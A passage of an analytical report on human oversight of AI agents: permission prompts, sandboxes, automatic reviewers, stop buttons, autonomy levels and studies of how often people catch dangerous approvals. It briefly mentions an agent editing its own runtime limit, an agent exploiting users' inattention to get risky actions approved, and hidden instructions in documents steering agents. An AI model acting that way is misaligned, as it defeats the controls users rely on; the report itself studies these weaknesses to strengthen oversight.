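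Moving trust from the agent to a control is worthwhile when the control is easier to check than the agent. Anyone can test whether a sandbox blocks internet access by trying to open a web page from inside it. But checking whether a reviewing model will recognise a harmful action nobody has thought of yet is about as hard as checking the agent. Because each feature requires the user to trust something different, it makes little sense to ask whether an agent offers "control" in general.

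### The features and their conditions

*Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) distinguishes control that prevents mistakes from control that limits the damage after a mistake. Most features in current agents are designed to prevent mistakes.

**Permission settings and prompts.** In Claude's apps, users can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read their calendar but wants to approve any invitation before it goes out. OpenAI promised, as Passi and Singh quote it, that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask permission before "actions of consequence". Anthropic's settings let the user choose which actions need approval, whereas OpenAI's promise leaves the product to judge which are consequential. A prompt works only if it appears before the harmful step and describes that step clearly, and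 if the user reads it. Anthropic admits that users sometimes ignore repeated prompts. Blocking an action doesn't depend on the user's attention, but the setting is coarse, because "send email" covers both the messages the user wants sent and the ones they don't.

**Plan approval.** Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the user the whole plan to edit or approve before the agent acts, and the user can still step in later. According to Anthropic, people tend to care most about judging the overall strategy. Plan approval works only if the agent keeps to the plan or reports when it departs from it, and Passi and Singh note that plans often change during a task. The plan also has to be specific enough to rule out the mistake. For example, an agent that relabels a hotel bill is still following the plan "Submit each expense." Approval is harder when an agent gives parts of the job to subagents, which are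 copies of the model working in parallel. Anthropic acknowledges that users can then no longer follow the work as a single thread, and it is still exploring solutions.

**Sandboxes and scoped credentials.** Like a sandbox, a scoped credential limits what an agent can reach. It is a digital key that opens only certain functions, so an agent can, for example, read a calendar but not change it. Budgets similarly limit computing time or tool calls. All these limits work only if the agent cannot change them. If an agent can edit a limit, like the one that Sakana AI's research agent tried to extend, compliance is largely up to the agent. The user must also be able to accept losing anything inside the boundary. A sandbox does not protect a folder if it contains the only copy.

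**Automatic reviewers.** According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, before each tool call runs, a classifier checks it for potentially destructive actions such as mass-deleting files, leaking sensitive data or running malicious code. After a block, Claude has to find another approach, and if it keeps trying the blocked action, the user eventually gets a prompt. Anthropic promised only less risk than with permission checks switched off. It warned that some risky actions might still get through and recommended isolated environments. The classifier can fail when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks the context to recognize that an action is dangerous. It might also miss a false expense claim, because filing one does not look destructive.

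**Live views and logs.** Many agents display their plan and current step as they work, and keep a record afterwards. This implies that users can see what is going on. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. The log contained all the information, but few users would read it to check an answer of two city names. Builders tend to display what the system can easily produce, but users need the few cues that reveal a failure. The record should also come from the harness, because a model's own explanation of its actions can be incomplete or wrong.

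An **undo** option restores an earlier state, such as the previous version of a file. It works if the effects stayed inside a system that keeps earlier versions and the user notices the problem before other people act on the result. For example, it may recover a deleted file but will not recall a sent email. Institutions can sometimes reverse effects that an individual cannot. Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage after trading algorithms cause a sudden crash.

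**Stop buttons.** OpenAI told users of agent mode that they could "easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point". A stop button gives control only if it works and someone knows when to press it.

Sorted by Passi and Singh's four components, the features look roughly like this:

| Feature | Knowledge | Observation | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | No | No | Yes | No |
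| Permission prompts | No | One action at a time | Yes | Refusal before the action |
| Plan approval | No | Intended steps only | Yes | Changes before the task |
| Sandboxes, scoped credentials | No | No | Yes | No |
| Automatic reviewers | No | No | Yes, by a model | Blocks before the action |
| Live views | No | During the task | No | No |
| Logs | Slowly, through use | After the task | No | No |
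| Undo | No | No | No | After the action |
| Stop buttons | No | No | No | During the task |

The knowledge column is almost empty. Users have to rely on an agent's documentation, published tests or their own bad experiences to learn how it fails. Every other column depends to some extent on this knowledge.

### When does a stop button help?

Suppose an agent takes a wrong step, and the harm becomes irreversible after time *T*. The user needs time *n* to notice and time *d* to decide, and the system needs time *s* to halt. A stop button prevents the harm only if *n* + *d* + *s* is less than *T*.

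If an agent mistakes 6,000 photos for duplicates and deletes ten per second, they will all be gone in ten minutes. A user who notices after two minutes, and needs another thirty seconds to be sure and press the stop button, loses 1,500 photos and saves 4,500. A user who checks every half hour will probably lose them all. The value of the same stop button therefore depends on how soon the user notices the mistake.

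With an email, *T* is close to zero. The message has gone by the time it appears in a live view, so even a perfectly attentive user cannot stop it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes the same point about trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before anyone can react, which would leave the traders' authority meaningless. OpenAI's promise addressed this problem, because the agent was also supposed to ask permission before consequential actions. When an action is instant and irreversible, the user's control depends entirely on that permission prompt.

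The user may also never notice. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents had to label video frames of walking fruit flies by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could check the work quickly by plotting the positions of both front legs. If the two lines did not move in opposite directions, something had already gone wrong. Most people would see only two wavy lines in the same plot, so in this case *n* is short because Ryo knew what to look for.

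But Ryo also described an error that his check would miss. Python indexing starts at zero and MATLAB indexing starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, so even an expert who watched the entire run would have no reason to press the button.

Users may therefore be able to stop an agent "at any point" even when stopping it would not help them. Stopping can also cause problems if it leaves a folder half reorganised or a claim half filed, so a stop button works best alongside an undo function.

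Designers can improve both sides of the inequality. Alerts for unusual steps shorten *n*, and holding each outgoing email for ten minutes lengthens *T*. The hold amounts to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, which gives a person limited time to veto an action. But a delay would not help with the shifted labels, because nobody would know to use it. Someone has to check that kind of work against an independent source before relying on it.

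## How much should be delegated, and when should an agent stop and ask?

Checking an agent's work takes time, and someone who checks every step might as well do the job themselves. So somebody has to decide which judgments to give the agent and which to leave with a person. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels reduce that decision to one number for a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

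An expense agent might read receipts and check them against the employer's rules by itself, suggest categories for the unusual ones, and file nothing until the traveller approves. Rating this agent's autonomy with a single number would hide that it cannot file alone, which is probably what the traveller cares about most. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work and doesn't merely replace them. The traveller who used to type in amounts now has the duller job of checking them.

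### The user's role as the measure

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. To show that developers choose the level of autonomy, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

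| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports when called on | Plan and direct everything |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan and the work, or take over a step |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks which literature to explore further | Comment, pause and request changes |
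| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a yes | Approve, refuse or supply access |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent does the planning in both. The difference is that a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent asks the user to confirm its decision to write a short bulleted document. Confirming a decision takes less effort than answering an open question, and probably gets less thought. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4. They also worry that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could take advantage of the user's inattention to get risky actions approved.

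The level alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has more autonomy in this sense than one that can reach email and files but asks before each step. For this reason, Zhu and Cai object to placing agents on any single scale. They would separately track the authority an agent has, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. The five levels have still caught on, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to decide how strictly a company should govern its own agents. Their labels can be confusing, though, because an older scale by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), uses "consultant" differently. In that scale, the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it. In the newer scale, the consultant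 is the user, and the agent takes the initiative.

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and to recertify it when its tools or surroundings change. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add approvals, then consultation, and so on until its success rate passed a chosen threshold. This fits poorly with their definition of the levels, because a poor agent that never consults anybody would fail the first round and get a lower level, although nothing in its design makes it ask. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but users also need to know whether it will ask for that help.

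### The price of a question

At every level except the last, the agent sometimes has to turn to the user, and simple arithmetic shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the harm would cost *L*. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, the interruption costs *k*, and the person catches a harmful action with probability *c*. The expected cost is then *k* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*). Asking is the cheaper option when

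*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

The agent should ask when the chance of harm, times the size of the loss, times the chance that the person catches the problem, is greater than the burden of interrupting them.

Take an agent about to pay an invoice, with invented numbers. One such payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong account and loses 5,000 dollars, so the expected loss is 5 dollars. Reading the prompt takes 20 seconds of an employee who earns 60 dollars an hour, or about 33 cents. If the employee catches 13.6% of bad payments, the check is worth 68 cents. At a catch rate of 89% it is worth 4.45 dollars. (The two catch rates are not invented. They come from Anthropic's comparison of human approvers with its automatic reviewer.)

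Asking is worth its cost in both cases, and would be at any catch rate above 6.6%. But asking the inattentive employee still leaves $4.32 of the original $5 expected loss, so a prompt can be worth showing even when it leaves most of the danger in place. The catch rate also determines how rare bad payments must be before the agent should stop asking. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is worthwhile only if at least about one payment in 2,000 goes wrong, while at 89% the threshold falls to about one in 13,500.

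The rule leaves out some costs, such as that of a person refusing a good payment, and it leaves out the effect of each prompt on the next. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get verification requests too often start approving them by habit. Suppose one more trivial prompt a day makes the employee slightly less careful, so that the catch rate on 50 payments like this one falls by a tenth of a percentage point. That costs another 25 cents (50 × 5 dollars × 0.001), nearly as much as the interruption itself. An agent that calculates the cost of each question separately will therefore ask too many. Tomašev and colleagues want routine steps to go through smoothly, and the system to require a justification or manual work when the stakes or the uncertainty rise.

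A harder problem is that the agent usually has to estimate *p* itself. If it estimates a 1 in 1,000 risk as 1 in 100,000, the check appears to be worth at most 5 cents and the agent goes ahead without asking. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an agent can always tell which actions are consequential. For payments and other clearly risky actions, it seems safer to have the harness make the agent ask every time, even though this will sometimes waste half a minute.

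### Irreversible actions and unclear wishes

The loss in the rule is the loss that remains after any repair. If the bank could recall 19 out of 20 mistaken payments at no cost, the expected loss would fall from 5 dollars to 25 cents, and it would not be worth interrupting even a perfect checker. A good undo function can therefore replace a prompt, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time.

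Besides not knowing whether an action will go wrong, an agent often doesn't know what the user wants. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, who worked on the meeting-scheduling system LookOut at Microsoft Research, treated this as a choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. The system uses the evidence so far to estimate the probability that the user has a particular goal. It then calculates the average value of each option, weighting its value with and without that goal by how likely each case is, and chooses the option with the highest average.

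Another set of invented numbers shows the result. Booking a meeting that the user wanted is worth 10 points, and booking an unwanted one costs 20. Doing nothing is worth zero. Asking is worth 8 points if the user wanted the meeting, because the question is a small nuisance, and costs 2 if not. The system should then do nothing when it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the user wants the meeting, ask between 20% and 90%, and book without asking above 90%. Now suppose the invitation goes to an important client and nobody can take it back, so that an unwanted booking costs 80 points. The upper threshold rises to 97.5%. Irreversibility makes it right to ask even when the agent is fairly sure. (Uncertainty about what people want is also central to the off-switch game, a model of when a machine has reason to let people switch it off.)

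Users are usually better at answering questions about their own preferences than about whether an action is dangerous. A user asked to choose between Tuesday and Thursday knows best which day suits them, but the same user may have no idea whether a long software command is dangerous and will probably click "approve". An agent that can ask only a few questions learns more from those its user can answer, so some dangerous actions need a different reviewer or a fixed limit.

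### Which properties of a task matter?

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task to consider before delegating it, several of which correspond to terms in the rule. Criticality, or how severe the consequences of failure would be, raises the loss. So does irreversibility, which distinguishes sending an email from drafting one. Uncertainty about the surroundings or the inputs raises the chance of harm. Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, affects the catch rate. Software that comes with tests requires little trust in whoever wrote it, whereas open-ended research requires either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision.

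Other properties of a task change the kind of oversight it needs. When a task is subjective, such as designing an attractive logo, no test can settle whether the result is good, so the person has to keep giving feedback. A task that depends on a lot of private context exposes more data, which is a reason to restrict who gets the task. Tomašev and colleagues accept that elaborate checks aren't worth the overhead for a short, predictable task with little at stake.

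Their advice on verifiability is probably the most useful in practice. If nobody can check the result of a task, the delegator should divide it into smaller parts until somebody can check each one. "Write a market report" might become a list of sources, a spreadsheet of figures with a link for each, and a draft that uses only those figures. A reader could check the sources and figures fairly quickly. Checking the draft would still take judgment, but less than checking a report produced as a single task.

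Permissions would depend on the same properties. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For critical work, it would get access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person had approved it. One reason to limit access this way is the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with valid credentials into misusing them. If an agent's access to the payment system has expired, instructions hidden in an invoice cannot get it to make a payment.

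As agents take over routine work, people lose the practice they need to judge difficult cases, so the catch rate in the rule may fall over time even if nobody gets tired. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could have done, to keep up their skills, but a company that measures only this month's output will find that hard to justify.

### When agents delegate to agents

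An agent can pass work on to other agents. A traveller might ask a personal assistant to arrange a trip, and the assistant might use a travel agent's AI, which might use a hotel's. If each of four such handovers preserved what the traveller meant 95% of the time, the whole chain would do so only 81% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues fear that each agent in a chain will carry out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, letting a small misunderstanding pass through the whole chain. They want agents to challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous.

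Authority should shrink each time one agent hands a task to another. The assistant may be able to read the traveller's whole calendar, but the hotel's agent needs only two dates. If the assistant passes on access to only those dates, an attacker who takes over the hotel's agent gets very little.

Accountability would run back up the chain. If the traveller's assistant (A) hires a booking agent (B), which hires a hotel agent (C), then B has to check C's work and answer to A for it even if C is at fault, though B can seek compensation from C afterwards. A checks B's own work and confirms that B checked C's. Because no traveller could audit a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority.

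The firebreak is a good way to decide when an agent should ask, since it ties the interruption to the point where responsibility would otherwise become unclear. But software has no money of its own, so "the agent accepts liability" can only mean that a company or an insurer does. The framework also relies on reputation records, digital contracts and markets for agents' services that would have to work across many firms. Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but don't report a test of it.

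### Giving reasons in advance

Two proposals from September 2026 shift more of the user's effort to before the agent starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose "Secretary Agent" handles dozens of messages an hour. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and turns down unimportant requests. There would be little point in having the agent if she approved every action, but if she reviewed only weekly patterns, she would learn that a result had leaked too late to prevent it.

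Baum and colleagues propose that the user write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must turn to her. It might tell the agent to keep unpublished work confidential, use a particular tone with collaborators, and hand over anything from a journalist. The agent acts within the agenda, and the user later reads its logs and justifications and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues compare this to a manager who sets goals and constraints beforehand and assesses the results afterwards. But a manager's staff pick up much of what matters from training and conversation, which an agent may not do, so its user has to spell out more.

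In the language of meaningful human control, the agenda is meant to make the agent track her broader reasons as well as her immediate ones. An agent can closely follow instructions like "send this draft" and "schedule this meeting" and still damage the group's standing over a few months.

People don't know all their reasons in advance. The student who wanted to see the email before OpenClaw sent it discovered that principle only when the agent broke it. Revising the agenda after each round helps with mistakes that the user can tolerate once. For other mistakes, the conditions for handing over to the user have to be broad enough to catch cases that nobody foresaw, which means more interruptions. Baum and colleagues present their method as an addition to live oversight, and they discuss the risk that it creates an illusion of control. The head of the group might leave confidentiality out of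 the agenda, the agent might ignore it, or she might stop reading the logs. They would still hold her answerable for what the agent does, because she had the chance to take precautions. She would be answerable even if she was not at fault, which is a heavy burden for someone who bought an assistant to save time.

Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", which would widen an agent's scope only where there is evidence of five things: a record of where its information and actions came from, firm limits on its authority, detection of failures, safe recovery, and human control that fits the risk. They argue that developers have so far documented agents' new abilities much better than checks and recovery. A more capable model might therefore need to be given less authority than a weaker one. For example, it is easier to justify delegating to a modest coding agent whose changes are tested than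 to a stronger general agent that clicks through someone's accounts.

Zhu and Cai call this a heuristic, and they don't say how much evidence is enough. By a statistical rule of thumb, an agent that has filed 60 expense claims without an error could still have a true error rate of about 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 claims without an error. Two months of good behaviour can justify dropping approvals for taxi fares, but it is almost no evidence about rare disasters. Where those are possible, the case for delegation has to rest on limits and recovery.

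### What users do in practice

Most people work none of this out. Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 shows how they behaved in Claude Code when its default was to ask about each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

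Anthropic thinks users build trust gradually and change how they supervise. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months, which seems to fit this account. The growth was steady, with no jump at each new model, so better models alone probably don't explain it. But these turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

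The default setting explains part of the pattern. Everyone started with manual approval, so people could only move away from it, and some may have taken a while to find out how. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, because the approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have left long before then. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which, as Anthropic notes, would by itself lead to more interruptions.

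The evidence for better supervision is weaker than it looks. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users already had enough help to continue alone. These figures don't measure how many serious mistakes users missed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets more interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions among staff as a sign that the agent could be given more independence. Both interpretations may be right, but then the number of interruptions can't establish whether supervision is good, whereas testing whether users catch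 planted errors could.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that people check fewer individual steps as tasks get more complex. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

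Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify vague requests, and only 11% were to get approval before acting. Most of the questions were about the user's wishes or missing information, so the user can usually answer them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

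Anthropic infers from these figures that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The inference also depends partly on comparing how long agents run with how hard a task they can complete, which Anthropic itself says are not directly comparable. Nearly half the actions in the wider sample were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see if it works, a test that isn't available to a lawyer who delegates a contract. Simply repeating the study would not show whether trust has grown since, because the automatic reviewer is now the default and a user who never changes the settings no longer approves each action.

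### Could an agent learn when to ask?

People's choices about their own data are no more consistent. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reported in December 2025 on an experiment in which participants decided what a simulated assistant could use from their calendars, travel bookings and financial apps. About 95% allowed automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared something that the task did not need. But participants withheld their Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that might require them. They were sensibly more cautious about finance, where 22% chose "share always", than about entertainment, where 56% did. When the assistant asked for data irrelevant to the task, the share of users who chose "share always" fell, as it should, but only from roughly 83% to 74%.

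The researchers then trained a system to predict these decisions from each person's past choices and those of similar users. Its accuracy was about 85% on more than 7,000 decisions, and more than 94% when it answered only where it was confident. An agent could use the system much as Horvitz suggested, acting on confident predictions and asking the user about the rest.

It would still get up to six in a hundred of the confident cases wrong, which is a lot for a passport scan. Its accuracy is also measured against what people chose, and most of them had shared data they didn't need to. A system that learns their habits will overshare on their behalf, and they will see fewer prompts that might have made them reconsider. Brian Sathianathan, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, warns that hidden instructions in a document could gradually shift what such a system treats as necessary.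 That may be tolerable for entertainment preferences. A fixed rule that the agent must always ask before sharing bank details is cruder, but a document cannot change it if the harness enforces it.

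## Do people who approve an agent's actions notice the dangerous ones?

A rule that forces an agent to ask for approval protects its user only if the user refuses the dangerous requests. In August 2026, when Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on how often people refuse such requests. The 13.6% catch rate in the invoice example came from this experiment.

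Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

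The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and approved the rest. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In a sample this large, chance would shift the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way. The decline is less certain because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and part of the decline would reflect differences between people. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation.

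### Most prompts approved, many plans rejected

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and a user who approved 97% would be refusing too many. We therefore can't tell attentive users from inattentive ones by the approval rate alone, without knowing which prompts they refuse.

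Testers in the experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the two groups are comparable, people notice danger to some extent. The same testers' refusal rate for safe commands would be a better comparison, but Anthropic did not publish it.

By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had also written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. The 97% therefore applies only to the prompts users still see.

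Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything. But that rate doesn't measure how often they notice dangerous plans, because rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different one, even when the first is safe.

Developers seem to focus on plans deliberately. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how they supervise coding agents, found that they put most of their supervisory effort into the plan so that less supervision is needed later. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found them using shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Some also assumed that the agent would follow its plan. Developers relying on these shortcuts would miss a dangerous command that appears in no plan and breaks no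 test. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the interviews can show that such habits exist but not how common they are.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it chose both the test and the figures to publish. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose database was in danger might read approval requests more carefully.

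Other features of the experiment could make people seem better at catching dangerous actions than they are at work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while many real ones are hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive user cannot judge from the prompt. The catch rate for developers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

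In a more general test, an outside group would follow developers on their own projects for several weeks. The group would insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands at random moments, record how many safe commands the same developers refused, and vary how much each approval prompt explained.

The closest independent evidence on developers is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking code and checking actions seem to be separate habits. This is risky because a command that deletes data, or a file read that exposes a password, may leave no trace in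 the finished code.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review.

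These answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Approving an action without close review also doesn't mean the action was harmful. The survey supports Anthropic's account of hasty approval but cannot confirm its catch rate.

### Experiments with other prompts

Two independent experiments measured approval decisions directly, though neither studied developers at work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to approve every action, and its members approved 40% of the overreaching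 ones. They were fairly selective. About 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was away.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless until someone knows what came before. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and only the report's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

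Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the approval prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but summarised the combined effect of the steps, and people approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the final drop could be due to chance.

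Better prompts also took longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the summary. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, that adds up to about 55 minutes instead of 27. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%.

| Experiment and prompt | People | Bad requests shown to each person | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
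| Anthropic, ordinary coding prompt | 1,053 | One in a session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, plain-language description | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of effects | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people caught far more of the dangerous requests when these were common and the prompts explained them. Dangerous requests are presumably rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's design is the most realistic of the three in this respect. The higher figures show how well people can do when they have reason to expect dangerous requests and the prompts make them clear.

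Showing people fewer prompts is not enough to make them notice dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that asking about every risky action can be less safe than asking less often. The result depends on how fast people tire, and this was not tested on people. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw 10 prompts because a model had approved the other eight actions, and they still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group set their own rules in advance, chose "ask me" for most of them, and saw 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop, but people who saw fewer prompts were no more selective.

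All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, even though the group that wrote its own rules let through the most overreach. Users' sense of control is therefore weak evidence that a control feature works.

### The ironies of automation

People had trouble supervising machines long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that when designers automate most of a job, the operator still has to do the parts they can't automate, watch the process, and take over when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and an operator who no longer runs the process by hand loses the practice needed to take over. The operator therefore needs more training than before, even though the job seems easier.

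Researchers on automation describe two related problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Loss of situation awareness means people no longer perceive and understand what is going on around them, so they are slow to spot a fault and struggle to correct it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had lost situation awareness and did not notice that their ship had drifted off course.

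Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply all these findings to AI agents. The evidence that they carry over is uneven:

| Problem | Evidence from people using AI agents | What still rests on other research |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Lower catch rate after many prompts in Anthropic's experiment | How it develops over weeks, and whether breaks cure it |
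| Automation bias | People approve harmful or unrequested actions in all three experiments | Whether the agent's proposal causes the error |
| Loss of situation awareness | Developers describe feeling distant from code they must review | Measured effects on noticing faults and taking over |
| Loss of skill | Mostly warnings and personal accounts | Effects of long-term automation, and of using chatbots for writing and analysis |

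None of the three experiments can show automation bias, because none compared people who saw an agent's proposal with similar people who decided what to do without one. A tester who approved a dangerous command may have trusted the agent too much, or may not have understood the command.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use. Someone has to supervise an agent while it runs, because developers can't test every sequence of actions it might take and a finished result can hide a bad step. That person needs attention, an understanding of the situation and knowledge of the task, but they say long use of AI systems weakens these capacities.

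They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate their systems using signals from users, such as approvals and complaints, but a tired user may approve a fluent, confident plan without checking it. If developers count that approval as a success, training may unintentionally favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that invite scrutiny. Users would then check even less, and their approvals would become even less informative about whether a plan is correct.

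Each step is plausible, but the evidence for some is thin. Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, interviewed the developers who treat plans and passed tests as proof. Other evidence comes from people using AI for different kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That is weak evidence on whether an experienced accountant who approves an agent's expense claims becomes a worse accountant. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a potential one and don't report a system that has gone through it.

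The argument also combines two kinds of decline, fatigue and loss of skill. A tired reviewer may recover overnight, in which case shorter sessions would help, but a reviewer who has lost the skill to judge the work needs practice doing it. Anthropic's experiment measured people within single sessions, so it bears only on fatigue. Loss of skill is much of what makes the slogan persuasive, but there is less direct evidence for it from people who supervise agents.

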